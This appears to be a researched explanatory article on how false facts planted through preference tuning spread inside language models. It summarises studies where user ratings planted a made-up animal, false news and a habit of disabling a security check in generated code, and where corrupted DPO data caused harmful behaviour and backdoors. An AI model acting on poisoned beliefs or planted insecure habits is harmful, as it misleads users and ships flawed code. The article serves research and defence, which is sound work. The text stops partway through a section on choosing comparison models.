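# Measuring how far a belief planted through preference tuning spreads inside a language model

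## Preference tuning, planted beliefs and what is meant by spread

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the prompt and the tokens before it. Researchers write it as $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and $\theta$ is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Nobody can read a list of facts from the weights, so we have to judge what a model "knows" by how likely the weights make different answers.

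Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to reproduce given answers, usually good replies to typical requests. In preference tuning, the last stage, the model produces answers, a judge marks which are better or worse, and training shifts probability towards the better ones. The judge may be a paid rater, another model, or a user pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

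Developers use preference tuning to make answers more helpful, less harmful and, as *MR-Align* (2025) notes, more factual. It can also make them less factual. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) planted made-up facts in a model using only prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback. A *planted belief* is a claim that training has made a model assert or act on, whether or not anyone intended it. Its *spread* is the set of questions and tasks on which the model behaves differently because of it.

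Suppose that, through malice or a shared mistake, the people rating a chatbot keep approving answers that put the Eiffel Tower in Rome and rejecting answers that put it in Paris. The developer trains the model on those ratings, and it now answers "Rome" when asked where the tower is.

### Learning from pairs of answers

The older way to train on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes it in three phases. The first is supervised fine-tuning. In the second, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to score answers in a way that predicts their choices. These choices are usually assumed to follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. In the third, the language model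 learns to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model.

The starting point is the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the language model, normally taken after supervised fine-tuning. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was trained on, and without a penalty the language model can end up producing only a handful of high-scoring answers.

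Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. The penalised objective has a known best solution: take the reference model's probability for each answer and scale it up or down according to the reward. Turn that equation around, and the reward becomes the logarithm of the ratio between the tuned model's probability and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to one prompt share that term, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. With $r_\theta$ standing for the logarithm of the ratio, written as a difference of two logarithms, it is

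$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,r_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\,r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $D$ is the set of comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The preferred answer is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$ and the reference model is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model.

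DPO trains the model to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. It gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

The loss can fall by the same amount whether a model has learned the new fact or only lost the old one. In the invented example, suppose the reference model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90 and "Rome" 0.01. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss on this pair is 0.693. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.626 if training doubles "Rome" to 0.02 and halves "Paris" to 0.45. It falls to the same value if "Rome" stays at 0.01 and "Paris" drops to a quarter of its original probability, 0.225.

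When $\beta$ is small, the model can drift a great deal. For the bracketed preference probability to reach 0.9, the odds of "Rome" against "Paris" must grow 81-fold when $\beta$ is 0.5, and about 3.5 billion-fold when it is 0.1.

### Learning from thumbs up and thumbs down

Users of a chatbot seldom compare two answers side by side. They see one and press a button, or don't. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO*, learns from single answers marked good or bad. The name comes from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The loss is

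$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y)\sim D}\left[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\right]$$

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is marked good} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is marked bad} \end{cases}$$

$$z_0 = \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\big)$$

The implied reward $r_\theta$ is the same log ratio as in the DPO loss, and it measures how much more likely the answer has become than it was under the reference model. The reference point $z_0$ is the model's overall drift, taken over its possible answers $y'$. The value $v$ is high when a good answer has gained more than $z_0$, or when a bad one has gained less. $\beta$ sets how quickly that value levels off, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest 0.1 for most cases. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$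 apply to good (desirable) and bad (undesirable) answers, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two applies to the given answer. If both weights are 1, the default, and the rating is written as $f = +1$ or $f = -1$, the loss simplifies to the form Hilel and colleagues use, $1 - \sigma(f\beta[r_\theta - z_0])$, averaged over all ratings.

KTO therefore rewards the model for making approved answers more likely, and disapproved ones less likely, than its general drift would explain. If the model makes an approved answer more likely by raising answers indiscriminately, $z_0$ rises too and the gain disappears. This gives a small degree of protection against unwanted spread. Computing $z_0$ exactly would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt. A model that had begun to favour "Rome" under every prompt would raise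 the estimate. But KTO does not adjust the weights through $z_0$, so a higher estimate changes how strongly each example affects training without returning unrelated answers to their earlier probabilities.

According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), even the drift constraint is implicit in DPO, carried by the reference model inside the loss. The loss is computed only from the answers in the training pairs. Neither formula has a term for whether an answer is true or specifies what should happen to a question that no rater saw. If rating one Eiffel Tower answer changes what the model says about Italian trains or Parisian museums, that change is a side effect, and the only way to find it is to ask the model those questions.

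### What "belief" means

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, give the working definition that a model believes a fact when it behaves as if it does, so repeating the fact is not enough. They put false facts in the prompt of a model trained to absorb them, and counted an answer as a failure if it cited the prompt as its source. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, also distinguish belief from parroting, and use *belief depth* to mean the degree to which a model treats a planted fact like knowledge it learned in ordinary training.

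Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether "belief" is a useful word for what language models do. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings (screening patients for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments) and asked for 16 different outputs per case, from stated probabilities to bets. They then tried to predict some outputs from the others through a single hidden number, interpreted as the model's degree of belief. The predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time for highly capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones. The study did not involve planted facts, but it bears on how to test for them, because any one answer is a noisy measure of the underlying belief, and a weak model may have little underlying belief to measure.

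A model can appear to hold a planted belief consistently and still reject it when asked a different kind of question. Slocum and colleagues planted the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, using synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on many generated documents that treat a claim as true. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false. Sutradhar and Roger doubt that behaviour alone can show whether a model believes a fact or has learned to go along with it, especially when training has targeted the behaviour being measured, so they also examine the model's internal activations.

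Researchers disagree about whether language models believe anything in a fuller sense. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) describes some who test models for beliefs and preferences and others who remain deeply sceptical. It defends a modest position in which a model's mental states need not match a human's. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) ask whether a model has a single set of beliefs or expresses those of different characters as the context changes. The behavioural definition does not settle these questions, but spread can be measured without answering them.

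### How model editing describes a fact

Most of the tests for spread come from model editing, the attempt to change a chosen fact in a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Its basic unit is a triple of subject, relation and object. An edit keeps the subject and the relation and replaces the old object with a new one:

$$(\text{Eiffel Tower},\ \text{is in the city of},\ \text{Paris} \rightarrow \text{Rome})$$

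The false claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome is a standard example in this field, though the version with raters is invented. In *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) wrote the claim directly into the weights of the language model GPT-J.

Preference tuning has also been used to edit knowledge. Rozner, Battash and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Adapted Direct Preference Optimization*, edit facts with a variant of DPO in which the new fact is the preferred answer and the model's current output is the rejected one. They chose DPO because it makes the new fact more likely and the current output less likely at the same time, while the reference model limits the drift. An editor specifies the triple (subject, relation and object), whereas a user rating approves a whole answer that may contain several claims, so someone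 who later wants to test the planted fact has to work out what the triple was. If the fact concerns something made up, there may also be no old object.

In *Editing Large Language Models*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) formally define a successful edit as one after which the model gives the new answer to inputs within the edit's scope and its previous answer to all others. This definition works well for rewordings of the edited fact but badly for its consequences. If an edit moves a tower from another country to Rome, the right answer to "Which country is it in?" becomes Italy, which is neither the new answer, Rome, nor the model's previous answer. In *OneEdit*, Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2024) set a stricter condition, that all knowledge other than the edited piece stays the same. They mean unrelated knowledge, but read literally, their formula would count "Italy" as damage.

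The consequences of a planted belief need their own category. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) describes two common kinds. A reversed relation goes from the object back to the subject, as in the question "Which famous iron tower stands in Rome?" A neighbouring relation combines the new fact with one the model already has, so "the tower is in Rome" and "Rome is in Italy" together imply that the tower is in Italy.

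### Four zones around a planted fact

These distinctions divide the questions one could ask a model into four zones. The table places one question from the invented example in each.

| Zone | Question | Answer before the ratings | Answer that fits the planted belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained question | Which city is the Eiffel Tower in? | Paris | Rome |
| Rewordings | I want to see the Eiffel Tower. Which city should I fly to? | Paris | Rome |
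| Consequences | What language do most people living near the Eiffel Tower speak? | French | Italian |
| Everything unrelated | Which city is the Louvre in? | Paris | Paris |

Someone who plants a fact on purpose wants it to change the model's answers to the trained question, rewordings of that question and questions about the fact's consequences. Anyone who assumes that the model behaves as if the claim were true should expect changes in the same places. These changes can still do harm, since a false belief can mislead more people when it also affects answers about its consequences. A change in the unrelated zone is a fault whether the planted fact is true or false. For example, a model that says the Louvre is in Rome has picked up a general leaning towards the word "Rome".

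Model editing has a score for each part of this map. *Edit success* is the share of direct questions, including reworded ones, that the model answers with the planted answer. *Portability* is the share of questions about consequences that the model answers consistently with the planted fact. *Locality* is the share of unrelated answers that training leaves unchanged. Published scores do not always follow these definitions. For example, Yao and colleagues count questions that replace the subject's name with an alias under portability, although these are closer to rewordings.

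The line between consequences and unrelated facts is the hardest to draw because, as Hase and colleagues point out, a new fact often fits many possible worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Similarly, if the tower is in Rome, someone may have moved it there or Gustave Eiffel's company may have built it there, and the Champ de Mars may or may not now have an empty lawn. Slocum and colleagues deal with this by writing a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the planted fact holds, and generating their training documents from it. Raters supply no such description, so the safer test questions are those with the same answer in every plausible version of the story, such as which language is spoken near the tower. Questions about the World's Fair of 1889 are better left out because their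 answers depend on the version.

The zones also need separate tests, because success in one is weak evidence of success in the next. In *But is it really in Rome?* (2022), Jacques Thibodeau tested the editing method of Meng and colleagues, mostly on the small model GPT-2. The edited model wrote as if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome when the prompt named the tower, but responded as if it had not been edited when he reversed the question and left the name out. Given prompts about Paris, it still placed the tower there. That method changes the weights directly, whereas training on ratings of whole answers can change far more of the model at once, so a fact planted through ratings could fail to show up on different prompts.

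## How ratings can plant a fact, and what the experiments found

A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one rated answer also changes the probability of answers that no rater has seen. A short calculation estimates which answers will become more likely and which less likely.

### What one training step does to other answers

The gradient of an answer's log-probability is a list with one number for each weight. Each number gives the rate at which the log-probability would rise if that weight rose slightly. Let $g_w$ be the gradient for the preferred answer and $g_l$ the gradient for the rejected one. For a single pair of answers, Rafailov and colleagues derive the gradient of the DPO loss, which in this notation is

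$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(g_w - g_l)$$

$$m = \beta\,r_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\,r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

The margin $m$ measures how far training has already separated the two answers. Each step of gradient descent moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, scaled by the learning rate $\eta$, so it changes them by $\eta\beta\sigma(-m)(g_w - g_l)$.

Now take a different prompt $x'$ and an answer $y'$ that nobody rated, with gradient $g'$. If the step is small, the log-probability of $y'$ changes by roughly the inner product of $g'$ with the change in the weights. (To compute an inner product, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results.) This gives

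$$\Delta \ln \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\langle g',\; g_w - g_l\rangle$$

Everything in front of the inner product is the same for all untrained answers. An answer becomes more likely if it depends on the weights in the same way as the preference for "Rome" over "Paris", and less likely if it depends on them in the opposite way. If the inner product is zero, the answer's probability doesn't change.

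Suppose a model has only two weights, and raters prefer "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" to "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". Let $g_w$ be (2, 3) and $g_l$ be (−1, 3), so the difference is (3, 0). With $\eta$ and $\beta$ both at 0.1 and a margin of zero, the factor in front of the difference is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005.

| Untrained question and answer | Gradient | Inner product with (3, 0) | Change in log-probability |
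|---|---|---|---|
| Language spoken near the Eiffel Tower: "Italian" | (2, 1) | 6 | +0.03 |
| City of the Louvre: "Paris" | (−0.5, 0) | −1.5 | −0.0075 |
| Capital of Australia: "Canberra" | (0, 0.2) | 0 | 0 |

If "Italian" had a probability of 0.02, one step would raise it to 0.0206. Twenty steps with the same gradients would raise it to about 0.036 and lower the probability of the correct answer about the Louvre from 0.90 to about 0.78. The change to the Louvre answer is damage, since only "Italian" follows from the planted belief. The same formula produces both changes, and it doesn't depend on whether an answer follows logically from that belief.

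Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split this kind of influence into the model's current probabilities, a measure of how similar the model's gradients are for the two inputs, and the direction in which the loss pushes. They illustrate it with a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. Given an image of a 4, the network assigns some extra probability to 9, because the two digits look alike and training on either affects both.

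The formula is exact only for an infinitesimal step of plain gradient descent. Real training takes many steps, and the gradients change between them. Many developers also use optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight separately. Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable during training, and report checks of this on both digits and language models. The formula is therefore more reliable for predicting which answers will move than how far they will move.

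The factor $\sigma(-m)$ starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows, but it shrinks slowly when $\beta$ is small. If "Rome" starts at 0.01 and "Paris" at 0.90, the odds of "Rome" over "Paris" must grow 90-fold before the two are equally likely. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the margin at that point is 0.45, and the factor has fallen only to 0.39. Training on the pair can therefore keep changing other answers well after the model has switched to "Rome".

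KTO, which learns from single ratings, leads to a similar formula without the subtraction. With both of its weights at 1, and $u$ standing for $f\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)$, one step on a rated answer $y$ with gradient $g_y$ gives

$$\Delta \ln \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\,\beta\,f\,\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)\,\langle g',\; g_y\rangle$$

A thumbs up reinforces an answer's wording and tone as well as its claim. If approved and rejected answers share wording, the effects of the ratings on that wording cancel only to the extent that the data contain both kinds of answer.

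### Shared words, and where the probability goes

When DPO compares the two answers in a pair, much of the effect of their shared wording cancels. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Both sentences about the tower begin with "The Eiffel Tower is in", so the terms for those words are the same in both sums and cancel when one is subtracted from the other. In the two-weight example, the second weight governs this shared wording, so its entry in the difference is zero. The cancellation is exact only up to the first word that differs. Identical words after that point follow different text, so their gradients no longer match.

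Shared wording can also work against the preferred answer. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, apply the one-step calculation to the two trained answers themselves. Writing $C$ for $\eta\beta\sigma(-m)$, they find

$$\Delta \ln \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx C\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta \ln \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx C\,\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\big)$$

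The preferred answer becomes more likely only if the squared length of its gradient is greater than the inner product of the two gradients. In the example, the squared lengths are 13 and 10 and the inner product is 7, so "Rome" rises by 0.03 and "Paris" falls by 0.015, as the raters would want. If $g_l$ were (3, 4) instead, the inner product would be 18 and both answers would fall, "Rome" by 0.025 and "Paris" by 0.035. The gap between them would still widen and the loss would still go down. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement. They show in simplified settings that the inner product grows as the two answers share more tokens. They also often observed that the rejected answer had the longer gradient, which makes both answers fall.

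When both answers lose probability, some other answer must gain it. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *likelihood displacement* for training that lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred answers. The paper calls this benign if the probability moves to equally good answers, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones, such as answers with the opposite meaning.

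Their simplest experiments used one prompt, which asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and one-token answers. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never". Averaged over ten runs, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, and versions of "Yes" were among the tokens that became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of the exact token "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because other spellings of the word replaced it.

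The explanation lies in the model's last layer, where each token has its own vector. In this setting, a DPO step favours tokens whose vectors point the same way as the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. The vectors for "No" and "Never" have a lot in common, and subtracting one from the other removes what they share. The remainder may have little to do with "No" and can happen to point towards "Yes".

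For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts which training pairs cause the problem. If $H^+$ is the sum of the internal vectors that the model computes while reading the preferred answer, and $H^-$ is the same sum for the rejected answer, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

CHES stands for centered hidden embedding similarity. The score has the same form as the condition for gradient entanglement, but uses internal vectors instead of gradients. On UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers, training on subsets with higher scores always led to a larger drop in the probability of the preferred answers. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the drop.

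In a more realistic experiment, Razin and colleagues trained chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the models' own answers. For more than 70 per cent of the requests, both answers were refusals. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these pairs cut its refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, although every pair with one refusal and one compliant answer favoured the refusal. The refusal rate did not drop when the researchers trained on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores.

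None of these experiments planted a fact, but the typical training pair for a planted fact has the features that cause trouble. The two answers share their subject, grammar and most of their words, and the names that differ are of the same type. Training against "Paris" could plausibly make the model more likely to say "Milan" or "France", either along with "Rome" or instead of it. A test that only checks whether the model has stopped saying "Paris" would miss this.

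Training a model to give one answer less often can also strengthen the answer it already favoured, which Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.70, "France" 0.20, "Rome" 0.09 and "Lyon" 0.01, and a training step pushes down only "Lyon". The step raises the score behind each of the other answers in proportion to its current probability, so the score of "Paris" rises most. With a fairly large step (one that raises the score of "Paris" by 0.70 and lowers that of "Lyon" by 0.99), the probability of "Paris" rises to 0.80, while "France" falls to 0.14 and "Rome" to 0.06. Most of the gain comes from "France" and "Rome", because "Lyon" started at only 0.01. In DPO, the upward push on the preferred answer offsets some of this, but raters who reject an answer that the model hardly ever gives may still reinforce the belief they are trying to replace.

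Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, which they trained with DPO on pre-written pairs of answers. They also tracked answers that were not in the training data, including rewordings of the preferred and rejected ones. Nearly all of these became less likely, while the log-probability of the text built from the model's own top choices rose from −113 to −63. Rewordings of preferred answers lost probability more slowly than rewordings of rejected answers, so the preference had spread to new wordings, but only in relative terms. They found another kind of spread in supervised fine-tuning, where the trained answer to one question also became more likely as an answer to other questions.

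Researchers have not agreed on the cause. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several studies that identify pairs of similar answers as the cause but measure similarity in different ways. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* treats the squeezing effect and likelihood displacement as the same thing, and traces both to the downward push on rejected answers. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) notes that two models can improve on the same objective while redistributing probability in very different ways. It is also unclear how much of this applies to KTO, the method behind most of the evidence on facts planted by ratings. Razin and colleagues left that question for future work.

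### Facts planted through user ratings

That evidence comes from Hilel and colleagues. In their main experiment, they trained Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with about seven billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers. One tenth of those answers supported a made-up claim that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle, and the rest were ordinary ratings from UltraFeedback. They compared an attacker who can write directly into the training data with one who can only submit prompts and ratings. In the multiple-choice test, the model chose between two statements, one with the planted claim and one with an ordinary answer.

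| Condition | Planted statement chosen | Planted claim in free answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | not given |
| Ratings only | 51% | absent at this scale |
| Ratings only, with prompts closer to the test question | 65% | absent at this scale |
| Direct access to the training data | 97% | 93% |

The first version of the study, from July 2025, gives the starting rate as 5 per cent in one place and 0.05 per cent in another. The 2026 version gives 5 per cent. The rise is large either way, but the ratio of the final rate to the starting rate is 100 times larger if 0.05 per cent is right.

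With two options, guessing would produce about 51 per cent, so the model had gone from almost always rejecting the claim to showing no preference. That fits a model that has lost its old answer at least as well as one that has learned a new one. Only the 65 per cent result suggests that the model leaned towards the planted claim. The difference between the two ratings-only conditions also agrees with the one-step formula, because prompts that resemble the test question should have similar gradients to it.

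The effect is much weaker in free answers, where the model has to bring up the claim itself, than in multiple choice, where it sees the claim among the options. When Hilel and colleagues trained the model using ratings alone, on up to 5,000 examples with up to 40 per cent of them planted, it went back to its earlier answers about both the made-up animals and the false news. With 10,000 examples, half of them planted, 16 per cent of free answers contained planted content. In a poster on the same work, Hilel and colleagues instead report 11 per cent for the made-up animals and 8 per cent for false news "at large training data volume", against 65 and 86.7 per cent in multiple choice.

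Part of this gap may come from the training rather than the way of asking, because the two columns describe models trained differently. For the free-answer tests, Hilel and colleagues used a learning rate five times lower and three passes over the data instead of one, because KTO could otherwise make the model collapse. With direct access, the claim still appeared in 93 per cent of free answers, so preference tuning can put a new claim into free text. It is still unclear how often ordinary users could bring this about.

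False news was easier to plant, at least in multiple-choice tests. The claims were plausible headlines about well-known subjects, such as a 9 per cent fall in the S&P 500 share index. In the July 2025 version, the model chose the false headline 75 to 87 per cent of the time with between 250 and 1,000 planted examples. In the 2026 version, the rate was 80.7 per cent with the standard set of 2,000 examples, up from 34 per cent before training. Hilel and colleagues attribute the high starting rate to the tendency of small models to make things up when asked vague questions about finance.

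Ordinary ratings did little to weaken the effect of the planted ones. When 10,000 ordinary examples accompanied 100 planted ones, the model still picked the false headline 73 per cent of the time. Hilel and colleagues conclude that success depends mainly on the number of planted examples and much less on their share of the data. They hypothesize that the gradients from planted examples all push the weights in a similar direction, while those from ordinary feedback push in directions largely unrelated to the claim. In the formula, ordinary examples would then contribute inner products close to zero, so adding thousands of them would neither strengthen nor cancel the claim. If this is right, a developer cannot rely on the volume of honest feedback for protection. Honest ratings of the same subject might help, though, because they could push directly against the claim.

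Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, found that corrupting 0.5 per cent of the preference data was enough to make models trained with DPO behave harmfully, compared with at least 4 per cent for backdoor attacks on an older reinforcement learning method. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. The researchers planted harmful behaviour rather than facts, so we can't infer from their percentages how many ratings it takes to plant a false belief.

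Hilel and colleagues also planted a habit of switching off a security check when writing code that connects to a website. With the standard 2,000 examples, the habit appeared in the model's free answers, where 60 per cent of its programs had the flaw. The model already knew how to write such code, so training only had to make it do so more often. The researchers suggest that overriding what a model knows to introduce a new concept is harder than shifting it towards something it already does. This would also explain why the made-up animal was so rare in free text.

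The 2026 version adds a test with DPO, but its conclusion is stronger than the results support. In the workshop abstract, Hilel and colleagues state that the effects persist under both KTO and DPO. The full text calls the effects comparable, but reports the planted statement in 11 per cent of multiple-choice answers and the planted claim in 5 per cent of free answers. It is unclear whether 11 per cent is the final rate or the increase over the untrained model. Either way, it is far below the 51 and 65 per cent that KTO reached with the same data. The run supports the claim that DPO can move a model in the same direction, but not that DPO is equally vulnerable. Because it is a single run with settings matched to KTO, it also cannot show that DPO is safer.

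### DPO as an openly used editing method

The DPO variant that Rozner and colleagues use to edit facts differs from plain DPO in how it produces the rejected answer. Suppose an editor wants to change the model's answer for Lionel Messi's birthplace from "Rosario, Argentina" to "Milan, Italy". Plain DPO lowers the probability of "Argentina" after "Rosario". This weakens the link between Messi and Argentina, but may also weaken the link between Rosario and Argentina, which is true and unrelated to the edit.

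In the adapted method, the model generates each token of the rejected answer after reading the new answer up to that point. After reading "Milan", the model is likely to continue with "Italy". "Italy" then appears in both answers after the same text, so it cancels out, and training changes only the city. The method also regenerates the rejected answer several times during an edit, so that training keeps moving the model away from its current answer.

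Rozner and colleagues made 100 edits in a row to LLaMA3-8B and tested the model after the last one. They compared their method with FT-M, which fine-tunes a single layer on the new answers. Each score is an average over the collections of facts they used for that measure.

| Method | Edit success | Portability | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted DPO | 90.2 | 40.9 | 41.7 |
| FT-M | 87.7 | 31.5 | 10.6 |

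The two methods scored nearly the same on direct questions, so a test of direct questions alone would have hidden most of the difference. Fine-tuning left only about a tenth of unrelated answers unchanged. Adapted DPO did much better, but it still changed more than half of them and answered only about two fifths of the questions about consequences correctly.

The comparison with plain DPO shows how the side effects build up. The next table gives averages for Qwen1.5-7B, another open model, over the three collections Rozner and colleagues used to compare the two methods.

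| Edits and method | Edit success | Portability | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 edits, plain DPO | 91.1 | 39.1 | 44.3 |
| 100 edits, adapted DPO | 90.3 | 37.2 | 46.4 |
| 500 edits, plain DPO | 84.6 | 35.0 | 26.9 |
| 500 edits, adapted DPO | 85.8 | 35.0 | 37.7 |

After 100 edits the methods perform about equally well. After 500, plain DPO has preserved far fewer of the unrelated answers, while the scores for consequences are the same. The gap is smaller on LLaMA3-8B, where locality after 500 edits is 28.5 for plain DPO and 34.8 for the adapted method. Another LLaMA3-8B figure looks doubtful, because the adapted method's portability on a collection of counterfactual edits nearly doubles, from 31.2 after 100 edits to 60.4 after 500, and none of the other models shows anything similar.

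Rozner and colleagues also ran general benchmarks, which proved a poor substitute for a locality test. After 100 edits to LLaMA2-7B with the adapted method, the average score on three benchmarks was 62.79, against 62.76 for the unedited model. On the same collection of facts, with the same model and number of edits, locality was 45.6, so more than half of the unrelated answers had changed while the benchmark average barely moved. The same limitation applies to the study of user ratings, where Hilel and colleagues rely on a general benchmark, TinyMMLU, for their evidence that the model was otherwise unharmed. The TinyMMLU score went from 63.2 to 62.9 per cent in the experiment with direct access. That result rules out a broad loss of ability, but many answers about neighbouring facts, such as other animals or other share indices, could still have changed.

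### Does preference tuning change only style?

These results bear on an older view that *LIMA* (2023) named the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. According to this view, a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for alignment, and *LIMA* used only 1,000. Those examples were written answers for supervised fine-tuning, not ratings, but many people apply the hypothesis to preference tuning as well. If it does apply, training on user feedback looks safe, since at worst it could change the model's tone.

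Later studies found the hypothesis partly right. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the superficial part of what alignment teaches and added it to models that had not been aligned. This was enough for safety and avoiding toxic language, but the models still trailed the fully aligned ones on mathematics problems and a test of truthfulness. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that suitable training after pretraining can greatly improve a model's ability to learn and use new knowledge, including on questions that combine several facts. They call the hypothesis an over-simplification at best.

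*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) attributes some of the disagreement to "knowledge" and "capabilities" never having had precise definitions, so that supporters and critics have often tested different claims. It may well be true that most ratings mainly reward tone, length and format. But the experiment with direct access contradicts the stronger claim that preference tuning cannot add a fact, because the model described a non-existent animal in 93 per cent of its free answers.

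There may be no natural line between style and fact in training. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 models on data ranging from one to the other. They found that information about a real-world event was not fundamentally harder to teach than information about writing style. The models generalised much better from questions and answers than from articles, but they had difficulty applying the new information in multi-step reasoning, even after training on similar examples. The study used fine-tuning and not preference tuning, but ratings are also given to answers to questions. A fact planted by ratings could therefore show up strongly in answers to direct questions and weakly in longer chains of reasoning.

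So far, there is no direct evidence of how far a fact planted through ratings spreads inside a model. Hilel and colleagues asked the model about the planted claims and ran a general benchmark, but they did not ask what would follow if wags existed or check whether answers about real animals had changed. Rozner and colleagues measured consequences and unrelated answers, but for facts that an editor had chosen and written out, with no user ratings and no ordinary feedback mixed in. Neither study tested whether a model would defend the planted fact when challenged, or rely on it in a task that does not mention it.

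## Choosing the models to compare and the way to score answers

To measure the spread that Hilel and colleagues left unmeasured, a researcher must first choose which models to question and what counts as the planted answer. Either choice can change the result by tens of percentage points.

### Models to compare

The first model to compare is the one before tuning, because it may already give the planted answer. Hilel and colleagues' model chose the false headline about a third of the time before tuning, so only part of its final rate came from training. A high starting rate is especially likely when the claim is plausible. Some of the false claims that Slocum and colleagues planted denied surprising events that took place after the model's training data ended, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria. The model often agreed with such claims before they were planted.

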